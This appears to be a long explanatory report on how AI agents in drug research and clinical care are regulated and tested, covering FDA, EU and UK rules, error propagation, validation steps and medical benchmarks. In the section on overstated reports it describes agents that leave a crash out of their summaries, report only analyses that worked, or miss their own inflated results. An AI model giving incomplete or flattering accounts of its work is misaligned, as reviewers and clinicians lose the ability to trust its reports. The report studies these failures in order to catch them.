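Jones Day's *EMA and FDA Align on Good AI Practice in Drug Development* describes adoption of the ten principles as voluntary. Ignoring them breaks no law, but a regulator can still reject a company's evidence under ordinary drug law. The eighth principle probably requires the most work from an agent's developer, because a good score for the language model alone would not satisfy it. None of the principles sets an acceptable error rate or a number of test runs, so a company could agree with all ten and still not know whether 50 test cases are enough.

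ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on conducting clinical trials, was finalised in January 2025. It took effect in the EU that July, and the FDA published it as non-binding guidance in September. The guideline isn't specific to AI. It makes a trial's sponsor responsible for contractors' work and says computer systems should be validated according to their importance to patients and results. In the UK, new binding regulations apply to trials from 28 April 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *MHRA*.

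Annex 22, an addition to the EU's rules for manufacturing medicines, would be much stricter. The July 2025 draft allows models in critical manufacturing steps only if they stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and it advises against using language models there. Under the draft, an agent could help write a report about a broken machine if a qualified person checked the report, but it couldn't decide whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale.

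### Is the project research on people?

A hospital that checks how well an agent works in its own clinics is usually doing quality improvement, which often needs no ethics approval. It is probably doing research if it randomly assigns patients to the agent in order to learn something that applies elsewhere. The boundary is unclear for AI projects because the same monitoring data can serve both purposes. The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) has asked for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research.

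US law requires an ethics board, called an institutional review board, to review most federally funded research on people. It also requires this review for clinical studies of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, whoever funds the study. A study of a device that could seriously harm patients also needs the FDA's permission. EU law requires ethics review for drug trials and for most studies that test a device's safety or performance, and each country runs its own committees. UK researchers apply to a research ethics committee, and trials of drugs and unapproved devices also involve the MHRA.

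Before collecting any data, a project team should ask the ethics office whether the project needs approval, even if the team expects that it doesn't. An ethics board can't approve research retrospectively, so a hospital that later decides to publish its results may be unable to do so.

### Does it handle patient data?

HIPAA, the federal privacy law, generally lets an American hospital use patient records for treatment and its own operations without asking each patient. The hospital must have a contract with any supplier that handles the records on its behalf. Using the records for research usually requires the patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or the removal of identifying details.

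The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and UK law both require a specific legal ground for using health data. They also restrict decisions that significantly affect someone and are made without meaningful human involvement. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in 2025 but kept tight limits on those that use health data. HIPAA has no comparable restriction.

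This matters more for agents than for most earlier software. If the renewal agent refused a patient's prescription in London or Paris, the clinic would need to show that a person had really considered the refusal or that one of the exceptions applied. A pharmacist's hurried approval would be weak evidence of real consideration. However, the July amendments to EU law widen the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a hospital check whether an agent works equally well for different ethnic groups.

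### Who may practise medicine or prescribe?

Permission to sell a device doesn't authorise it to prescribe. Each US state decides who may practise medicine, and Utah had to waive some of its rules to let an AI system renew prescriptions. EU countries set their own rules on prescribing. In the UK, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 limit prescribing to listed professions, such as doctors and qualified nurse or pharmacist prescribers.

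An agent therefore usually has to work under a licensed clinician's authority. A doctor might prescribe a range of doses and let the agent choose within it by fixed rules. Local law determines how far a prescriber can delegate, so a hospital should get written confirmation from its lawyers or the licensing board that this arrangement is lawful. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some US lawyers also question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's job.

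### Guidance for hospitals

Scheduling, billing and message-drafting agents often fall outside medical device law, so the hospital may be the only one checking them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up AI governance, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, check for risk and bias, monitor performance, report safety problems confidentially, and train staff.

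The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It is still a useful list for a hospital with no AI policy, because it applies to tools whether or not the FDA regulates them. It gives less help with questions specific to agents, such as which permissions to withhold. CHAI has since produced a separate framework for testing agents, which Burugupalli and colleagues see as a source of evidence for their VITAL method.

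### Three systems, six questions

The answers differ greatly for an agent that proposes drug hypotheses from published papers, one that ranks hospitals as trial sites, and one that changes heart-failure patients' doses:

| Question | Hypothesis agent | Site-selection agent | Heart-failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | No | No | Yes, in all three places |
| Only supports a clinician? | Does not arise | Does not arise | No, it acts by itself |
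| Evidence for a drug application? | No; later experiments supply it | Possibly, if its choices affect the results | Not normally |
| Ethics approval? | Not for reading papers | The trial needs it; the ranking alone usually doesn't | Yes, for a clinical study |
| Patient data? | None | Often only hospital totals | Full records, and automated decisions |
| Licence to prescribe? | Not needed | Not needed | A clinician's authority or a waiver |

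The hypothesis agent faces the fewest rules. The EU AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Different rules would apply if the company connected the agent to patients' records or gave it human tissue samples to analyse.

The site-selection agent is the hardest to classify. If it only saves staff time, it falls outside the FDA's draft framework. But if it favours large city hospitals because they enrolled patients quickly in the past, the trial might include few rural patients, and its results might not apply to them. Jones Day gives trial design and patient recruitment as examples of where the ten principles could apply. A sponsor would be wise to keep the agent's rankings and the reasons for them, which takes little effort and would help if a regulator asked why the trial enrolled the patients it did.

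Almost every rule applies to the heart-failure agent. Its maker would need the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States. In the EU it could well be a Class III device, because a wrong dose can kill, and the AI Act's duties would apply from August 2028. Limiting it to advising a cardiologist would remove the prescribing problem, but it might still be a device under US law if it analysed signals from an implanted heart monitor.

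### Where the rules leave gaps for agents

Existing rules give little detail on autonomy. Burugupalli and colleagues found that the rules also set no minimum requirements for controlling an agent's tool permissions or securing hand-offs between agents. Many documents call for logs, but few define what a log of an agent's work must contain.

The FDA acknowledged some of these problems in a discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests testing these devices somewhat as medicine tests clinicians, by combining benchmarks with evidence from clinical settings. Benchmarks for agents could test whether they plan and carry out long tasks safely, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled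 Medical Devices* (2026).

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. An agent might remind a heart patient to weigh herself, then answer her question about swollen ankles, and finally tell her to take an extra water tablet. The reminder is probably not a device function and the last instruction almost certainly is, but there is no rule for deciding which message was the first to count as one. The FDA recognises that a conversation can gradually become more directive, and has asked for advice on how to handle this.

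Binding answers may take years. The FDA says its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and doesn't consider whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington points out that key guidance came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, published in 2019. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

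The UK has gone further in deciding what it wants. On 10 September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA proposed "L-plates" for new AI models, named after the plates that learner drivers display. A new model would first work under close supervision, then gain fuller authorisation based on its record with patients (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission similarly thought agents should demonstrate capability over time before taking on more complex work, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*.

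The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, but that did not change the law. For now, a developer can apply to the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for AI devices. HRA's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the Airlock's third phase will focus on monitoring devices after they enter use.

### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

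The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's two measures of risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. European device makers object to meeting the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation in parallel, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that they did not get a single route for medical technology.

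The argument about access has some merit. In the rural county where the clinic could not hire anyone, an autonomous system would have brought 150 more people's blood pressure under control. A two-year wait for approval would mean 300 fewer person-years of controlled blood pressure, and that loss would not appear in any incident report.

The case for stricter rules is that software repeats its mistakes. If an agent mishandles one potassium result in 1,000 and makes 200,000 dose decisions a year, it makes 200 mistakes. A clinician who makes 2,000 decisions at the same error rate makes two. The UK commission found that self-declared Class I products leave regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's research thought the current framework was not enough to ensure safety and performance standards.

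Removing duplicate paperwork seems like an easy improvement, since a second file about the same test doesn't make patients safer. Accepting weaker evidence for agents that change treatment by themselves is much harder to justify, because trials haven't yet shown that they do this safely. The L-plate approach could give some patients earlier access while that evidence accumulates. The FDA is considering a related approach, in which it would accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

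Both ideas depend on someone doing the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a UK charity that researched public opinion for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems for this. The commission wants contracts to divide these duties between makers and healthcare providers, so that they don't all fall on frontline staff. A hospital can do this in its next contract, without waiting for a new law, by naming who must report a model update, who retests the agent and who pays for the work.

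## Checking what a research agent produces

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and carried on, so later decisions could be based on the wrong answer.

A copying mistake is enough to start this. Chemistry software usually identifies a molecule by a line of text called a SMILES string. The string for paracetamol, a painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose, is CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1. Suppose an agent has to check paracetamol's side effects and drops the three characters "(O)" while copying. The shorter string is still valid, but it describes acetanilide, an older painkiller that doctors abandoned because it stopped blood from carrying oxygen properly. The error could then spread like this:

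1. The agent searches a side-effect database for the shorter string and finds no entry.
2. It records "no known liver side effects", although the database simply had no information.
3. It ranks the molecule above others whose liver risks it did find.
4. It leaves liver cells out of the experiments it proposes.

No program crashes at any point, and the final report looks complete.

Agents often give their tools the wrong molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared a specialised drug-discovery agent with three general coding agents. In cases where the agents had chosen the right tools in the right order, each general agent gave its tools the wrong molecule in 398 to 494 actions, and the specialised agent did so in 111. A reviewer who checked only which tools the agents used would have missed all of these errors.

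Agents may also fail to fix the original mistake. In a case study in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an agent predicted the wrong product for a chemical reaction, then kept retrying its queries about that product's properties. An early mistake can waste a lot of work. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a form of a protein with no role in the disease, which makes the whole subsequent search for molecules worthless. Its developers want each stage's output to pass a quality check before the next stage begins.

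### How errors add up

If an agent is 99% reliable at each step, it has an 82% chance of finishing a twenty-step task without error. At 98% reliability, that chance drops to 67%, so the share of runs with an error nearly doubles.

| Steps in the task | Error-free runs at 99% per step | Error-free runs at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

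These figures assume that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. In practice, one error makes others more likely. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that by the sixth step, small models' own earlier mistakes had reduced their normal ability by roughly 70%. This effect makes runs with an error much worse, so an agent that makes one mistake is likely to make several. It doesn't reduce the number of error-free runs, because those runs contain no earlier mistake.

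Errors can also share a cause. An agent that fails 18% of the time might fail at random, or it might fail every time on the same 18% of questions, and running it again helps only if the failures are random.

If a check catches and fixes half of the errors at each step, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.5%, and about 90% of twenty-step runs finish without an uncorrected error. But agents seldom correct their own errors. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) introduced disturbances into long scientific tasks, and only 17.1% of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they began had disappeared by the end.

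Some errors are harmless, and the most common ones aren't necessarily the most serious. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) studied agents that search for information and found that missed checks were fairly rare but more likely to occur alongside a wrong final answer.

An agent's first few steps deserve the most attention. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) recorded AI systems doing scientific tasks. Of the 116 runs with an error, 68.1% first went wrong when the agent first used a tool. This is partly due to the test setup, in which using a tool was usually the agent's first substantive step. Still, a person can check the first search in a minute or two, before the agent builds on it.

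Nobody can yet give a typical error rate for biomedical agents because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* points out, published studies differ too much in their tasks and definitions of error. An organisation therefore has to measure its agents' error rate on its own work.

### Repeating the analysis

*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* argues that an agent can spread one false statement through so many queries, analyses and documents that even a responsible user couldn't reconstruct what happened. That seems too pessimistic if the agent keeps a full log, which trajectory testing can use to check each step.

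The simplest trajectory test is to run the agent several times on the same task and compare the runs. This shows whether the agent is consistent, but not whether it is right. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Human researchers had already published an analysis of these data, so the agent's work could be compared with theirs.

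In nine runs, the agent received only the aims and had to write a plan and carry it out. One aim was to measure how long eyes took to reach good vision. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. Only two runs had the right number, and the other seven included 5,794, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. Six of those seven came from two versions of the product and shared the same fault in how they applied a cut-off value. Testers should therefore repeat some runs with a different model or programming language, and have a person investigate any disagreement.

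The two best plans led to the worst results. One of them excluded the number of injections from the statistical model, but the agent's code included it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer who approves an agent's plan still has to check the code.

In nine further runs, Wu and colleagues gave the agent a detailed plan, which included an instruction to leave out the injections and the reason for it. Seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes, but the agent still put injections into the model. In the published analysis, each five extra letters on the eye chart was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision. In four of the eight runs, the figure was only 22% to 26%.

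In one of those four runs, the model also looked more accurate than it was. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the published analysis. The agent had split the patients' histories into too many pieces, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. Counting the rows would have revealed this error, which was not visible in the results alone.

Rerunning the agent's code on a clean copy of the data confirms that the reported numbers come from that code, but doesn't show that the code is right. For example, rerunning the program that found 5,794 eyes would produce the same number, even if that count were wrong.

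Agreement with a human analysis doesn't prove that an agent's result is correct either. Wu and colleagues found that the published analysis had broken an assumption of its own statistical method and had not accounted for some eyes belonging to the same patient. None of the agent's original runs tested for such problems. When the researchers later asked for standard checks, the agent carried out one of them in 17 of 18 runs. An organisation should write the checks it wants into the agent's instructions. Newer models may need less prompting, but adding a sentence to the instructions takes almost no effort.

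### Planting errors and removing files

Testers can also put a known error into an agent's work and check whether the agent recovers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changed one input in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but plausible value. Of 516 runs that had succeeded without the change, 286 (55%) failed with it. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. Some of the models were old, so the exact failure rate matters less than the method, which a laboratory can copy.

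The planted errors should resemble real ones. The calculator in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) sometimes returns a number that is off by one or has two neighbouring digits swapped. A model can catch these errors by redoing the calculation. The test also has a chemistry version with values such as a molecule's energy, which the model can't work out for itself, so it needs a second source to catch an error.

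Clear instructions seem to help a great deal. In *Evaluating open LLMs for agentic analysis orchestration in a typical biomedical lab*, Nekrutenko (2026) had models write programs to find genetic variants in samples from a mother and child, and sabotaged the software tools in seven ways, such as silently cutting a file short or producing it in the wrong format. The models' plan told them to check the output of every step and log any failure. With this plan, Anthropic's small Haiku model worked around the fault in 21 of 36 tests. In the other 15, it skipped what it couldn't repair and recorded the problem. It never fed a damaged file into the next step. This was one fairly routine analysis, but the result is encouraging because the instructions take little effort to write.

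A good first test is to remove a file that the task needs, such as the laboratory results from one hospital. The agent should report the gap and either stop or clearly limit its conclusion. It fails the test if it estimates the missing values or leaves the hospital out without saying so.

If an agent retrieves the wrong number at step three of one of these tests, every later number will differ from the answer key, even if the agent does the later steps correctly. *Invocation-Level Reliability* recommends giving credit for a step that follows correctly from the value the agent has. Scoring this way shows where the fault began and which component needs repair.

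Testers should also compare individual results, because these can change while the totals stay the same. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an agent chose 402 of 2,009 compounds for laboratory tests, using a tool that predicts whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells. Blocking it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Under one kind of disturbance to the tool, the list of chosen compounds changed in six of eight runs. Every change swapped one known blocker for another, so the list always contained 351 known blockers and its overall score stayed the same, even though a chemist would have tested different compounds.

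### When there is no single right answer

Many research questions have no reference answer to check an agent's output against. Experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed for VITAL described systems that gave wrong advice even though every part worked. In one, the site-ranking agent's hand-off left out hospitals' current capacity. In another, an agent for rescuing delayed trials can correctly detect a shortfall but attribute it to the hospitals when the real cause is the entry criteria.

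For example, a trial might need 40 new patients a month but get only 20. Its hospitals screen 100 people a month, and 60 fail a strict kidney-function limit. An agent given only the enrolment figures may recommend adding more hospitals, but that would be expensive, and the new hospitals would turn away the same share of patients. If the trial's doctors agreed that a looser limit was safe and half of those 60 people then joined, the trial would enrol 50 a month.

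Testers can check the hand-off even if experts disagree about the best rescue plan. They could prepare two versions of this trial with the same shortfall, one caused by the kidney limit and the other by hospitals screening too few people. If the agent gives the same advice for both, it isn't using the screening records. The trajectory then shows whether the agent failed to retrieve the records, lost them in a hand-off or ignored them.

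Experts still need to judge the recommendation itself. Two or three specialists should write down what they would do before they see the agent's answer, because a confident answer could influence them. They can then judge whether the agent's advice is acceptable, even if it differs from theirs, and whether its reasons are sound. Experts are most needed for questions about who should join a trial and what it should measure. In a study cited by Burugupalli and colleagues, AI-written trial designs agreed much less with the comparison designs on these points than on recruitment and treatment.

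### Reports that overstate or leave things out

An agent's account of its work may be unreliable even when the work is sound. In one run on the eye data, the agent's program crashed. The agent fixed and reran it, but its summary gave the new results without mentioning the crash. The numbers in most summaries matched the logs. The agent was worse at explaining what the numbers meant, and a clinician found only 8 of 17 written accounts fully satisfactory. Two runs contained clinically important errors.

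If an agent tries five analyses and reports only the one that worked, a reader will think the evidence is stronger than it is. With five independent tests of a drug that does nothing, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Asking the agent to review its own work isn't enough. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that compared two weather-forecasting systems. After an error message, it corrected one half of a formula but not the other, and a one-character mistake inflated the main result. Both systems' figures grew by the same factor, so the comparison still looked right, and the agent's self-review found nothing. A drug laboratory could have the same problem if an agent correctly ranked ten compounds but overstated the potency of all ten.

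The best remedy is to build part of the report from the log without a language model. A simple program can list every failed step, rerun, missing file and discarded analysis. A reviewer can then compare the agent's summary with this list.

### The FDA's seven steps

A company that uses an agent's output in a drug application has to convince a regulator, as well as itself, that the output is reliable. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for doing so. Companies should check for a final version before they rely on the details.

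Suppose a company has given a new drug to 3,000 people and has to report possible liver injuries. An agent reads everyone's laboratory results and medical notes and lists possible cases for two liver specialists.

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which of the 3,000 people may have a liver injury caused by the drug? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The agent lists possible cases and the specialists decide on each. Nobody reads the other records |
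| 3. Assess the risk | High influence and high consequence, so high risk |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Mix 59 known cases from older trials with 500 people who had no injury. The agent must find all 59 |
| 5. Carry out the plan | The agent finds 57 |
| 6. Document the results and any departures from the plan | Report both misses and their cause |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use | Not yet |

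Step 3 combines two judgements. *Model influence* is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence. It is high here because a case the agent misses will never reach a specialist. *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do. It is also high because missed injuries could make a dangerous drug look safe. The company can reduce the model's influence by adding another way to find cases, but this doesn't change the consequence of a wrong decision.

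The draft lets the company choose the size of the test and encourages it to discuss the plan with the FDA early. The 59 cases come from a calculation. If the agent missed 5% of cases, its chance of finding all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score would therefore be fairly good evidence that it misses fewer than 5%.

Finding 57 of 59 is about 97%, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%. The company set its threshold before the test, and lowering it afterwards to call this result a pass would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

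The trajectories show why the agent missed two people. One hospital reported bilirubin, a substance that builds up when the liver fails, in milligrams per decilitre, but the agent read the figures as micromoles per litre. A result of 2.8 milligrams per decilitre equals about 48 micromoles per litre, more than twice the upper limit of normal, but the agent read it as 2.8 micromoles per litre and treated it as harmless.

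The draft lets a company respond to a poor result by adding other evidence, testing more rigorously, adding controls, changing the model or abandoning the use. The company could have an ordinary program convert all the units and flag for the specialists anyone whose liver results cross a fixed limit, whether or not the agent lists them. That would reduce the agent's influence from high to perhaps medium. The company would need to repeat the test with new cases, because it had designed the fix around the old ones.

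Testing each part separately would not be enough. *ClinAgent*, which used a single Phase 2 study to evaluate AI tools for processing trial data, warns that validating the tools doesn't validate a whole submission. In the liver example, a case could be lost between the agent and the conversion program even if the agent read the notes perfectly and the program worked.

### Which checks to do first

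A check is worth doing if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. If 18% of an agent's runs contain an error that would ruin a $20,000 experiment, the average loss is $3,600 per run. A $500 check that catches half of those errors saves $1,800. A sensible order starts with checks that take seconds:

1. **Automatic checks.** A program can check units, count rows and compare each molecule's string with its name in a second database. The last of these would catch the paracetamol error. Checking only the chemical formula is weaker. In *Crucible* (2026), which tested 14 models on chemistry tasks, the most common error in analysis was a molecule with the right formula but its atoms joined in the wrong arrangement.
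2. **Source checks.** A researcher opens the papers or database entries behind the few claims that matter most. This takes minutes, and would show that "no known side effects" really meant "no entry".
3. **A rerun of the code** on a clean copy of the data.
4. **A fresh analysis by a different model**, with a person looking into any disagreement.
5. **Planted errors and missing files.** These take a day or two to prepare. The laboratory can reuse them whenever the agent changes, but should add new ones in case someone has tuned the agent to the old set.
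6. **A specialist's own analysis**, done without seeing the agent's answer. This can take days, so it makes sense to reserve it for results that will decide what happens next.
7. **An experiment in the organisation's own laboratory.** It should include a compound known to work and one known not to, which would show whether the test itself is reliable.
8. **Replication by an independent laboratory**, which may take months. The second team should work from the written methods and use its own cells and its own supply of the compound. If the first laboratory had a mislabelled bottle or a contaminated batch of cells, all the earlier checks could have come out clean. A company should pay for this before it starts testing a drug in people.

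## Testing a clinical system before it affects patients

A drug company can use a laboratory experiment to catch errors that its other checks missed. In patient care, the equivalent experiment is treating a patient, so a hospital has to find as many faults as it can beforehand. It can test a system in four stages: public benchmarks, simulated patients, its own past records, and shadow mode, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody uses its outputs in care. Each stage usually costs more than the one before and resembles real care more closely, so it makes sense to reject weak systems early.

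### Public benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and marks the answers the same way. It is an easy way to rule out models that lack medical knowledge, but it stops being useful once most models do well. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 medical benchmarks and tested eight models on the eight most promising. Three tests of medical knowledge had become too easy. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, no longer distinguished well between the models.

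OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with patients, paperwork or research. Physicians wrote marking criteria for each conversation, and a language model marks the answers. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 at launch, while physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a newer model had reached 63.4 by September and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9.

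The score measures how well answers met the physicians' criteria, so a score of 63.4 doesn't mean that 37% of the answers were dangerous. The test is also deliberately hard, and about a third of its examples come from physicians trying to expose models' weaknesses. The physicians' lower score doesn't show that they give worse care, because a doctor answering a colleague may leave out points that both take for granted.

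OpenAI built this test and ran its rivals' models on it, and other rankings have different winners. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* in October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked just ahead of it in *InclusionMed*. OpenAI's comparison included neither model, but rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra led *InclusionMed*'s reasoning tests, yet it succeeded in only 16% of runs on a set of American administrative tasks, such as getting an insurer to authorise treatment, while the best models succeeded in 25%. For a hospital that wants a billing agent, the results on administrative tasks are more relevant than those on reasoning.

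Small differences between published scores mean little. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran HealthBench on a model that OpenAI had also tested on it, but used a different language model to mark the answers. The model scored 6.9 points higher than in OpenAI's test on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions.

### Harm from what a system leaves out

The NOHARM benchmark, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), measures potential harm directly. It has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and lists 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that doing it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. Scores near 5 mean the choice could go either way. An action counted as severe only if all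 three physicians agreed.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug, and her doctor asks whether she can continue treatment. One model recommended giving her protective drugs and then the next infusion. That is an error of commission, because the recommendation was harmful. Failing to refer her to an allergy specialist would be an error of omission.

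Following the advice of 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These rates assume that a doctor treats the answer as complete and follows it. The marking was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would add themselves.

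*IatroBench* (2026), a second benchmark with a preregistered analysis plan, found the same pattern. All six models scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by commission. Claude Opus, one of the models tested, also did the scoring and got the lowest score for omission harm. The ranking therefore deserves some suspicion, but the gap between the two kinds of harm appeared in every model.

Omissions are hard to find by reading a system's output, so testers need to write down what a good answer must include before they see the system's answer. They should also vary the wording. NOHARM made ten versions of each case by adding details that should not change the advice, and every model did worse on them.

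Benchmarks don't settle whether hospitals should prefer specialised clinical tools. In NOHARM, tools that search the medical literature before answering had the lowest error rates. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, in which general models outperformed specialised tools. How people access a model may also affect its performance. When the NOHARM team typed some of the cases into products by hand, the products scored lower than through their programming interfaces, although the tests took place at slightly different times. Hospitals should therefore test the product their staff will use.

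### Simulated patients

A patient-facing agent has to gather facts by asking questions, so testers can have an actor or a second language model play the patient. This lets them test rare, dangerous situations as often as they like. A clinic might wait months for a pregnant patient to request lisinopril, but it can simulate 300 such requests in an afternoon.

The simulated patients should be difficult. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 300 cases in which patients might forget dates, ramble, panic, use vague words or hide their drinking. A separate check blocked replies that contradicted the patient's record, such as a mention of a diabetes pill the patient didn't take. Diagnostic accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than with ideal patients, and conversations were 34% to 55% longer. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them,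 and the smallest were affected most. The best models of late 2026 probably perform better, but a hospital can use the same method to check.

Simulated patients are still easier to talk to than real ones. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that patients played by language models tend to be polite, orderly and medically coherent. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) repeated their study of the British public using simulated users in place of real people. The simulated users did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

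Testing with real users also showed that small differences in wording can change a chatbot's advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A hospital could run a similar test with volunteers before it relies on a patient-facing agent.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent handles 250 simulated patients without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

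(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent handles 250 test cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, an agent handling 20,000 requests a year would fail 240 times. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The rule assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, that someone would recognise every failure, and that the cases are independent. Reworded copies of the same case are not independent. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 11 versions each of 100 cases, and results within a case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. The usual correction, which divides the number of items by 1 + 10 × the correlation, leaves the equivalent of about 116 to 183 independent cases. A clinic that rewords 250 cases until it has 3,000 therefore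 hasn't shown a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

### A developer's study of 300,000 test calls

The largest published safety test of a patient-facing agent comes from the company that makes it. Hippocratic AI's Polaris phones patients to prepare them for a colonoscopy, for example, or to tell them that a mammogram was normal. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, report 306,965 test interactions with 6,527 US clinicians, almost all of them nurses. The review had three tiers:

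1. Clinicians talked to the agent and flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. The company's own specially trained nurses decided whether each flagged concern was valid and how serious it was.
3. Independent physicians ruled on the complex cases.

Over four versions of the system, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%, and advice that risked death from 0.05% to 0.00%. The confidence interval for the final version, 99.53% to 99.63%, suggests that it handled roughly 60,000 of the interactions. If none of those involved a severe error, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate below about 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence.

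That would be an excellent result, but it depends on how many errors the first tier caught. The later tiers examined what the clinicians had flagged, so an error that nobody noticed during a call would probably count as correct advice. Omissions are the most likely to be missed, because a nurse playing a patient may not notice a question the agent never asked. If clinicians noticed only half of the severe errors, the limit would rise to 1 in 10,000.

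The paper's figures also don't fully match. A separate summary gives 99.38% correct advice for Polaris 3.0 and 99.90% for Polaris 4.0, and neither equals the 99.58% for the final tested version. The same summary puts human clinicians at 81.16%, which is a fair comparison only if the clinicians handled the same calls as Polaris and reviewers marked both in the same way.

Between June and August 2025, the share of live calls that the agent transferred to a person fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. This may reflect fewer unnecessary transfers, as the company says, but the share would also fall if the agent had begun failing to transfer calls that needed a person.

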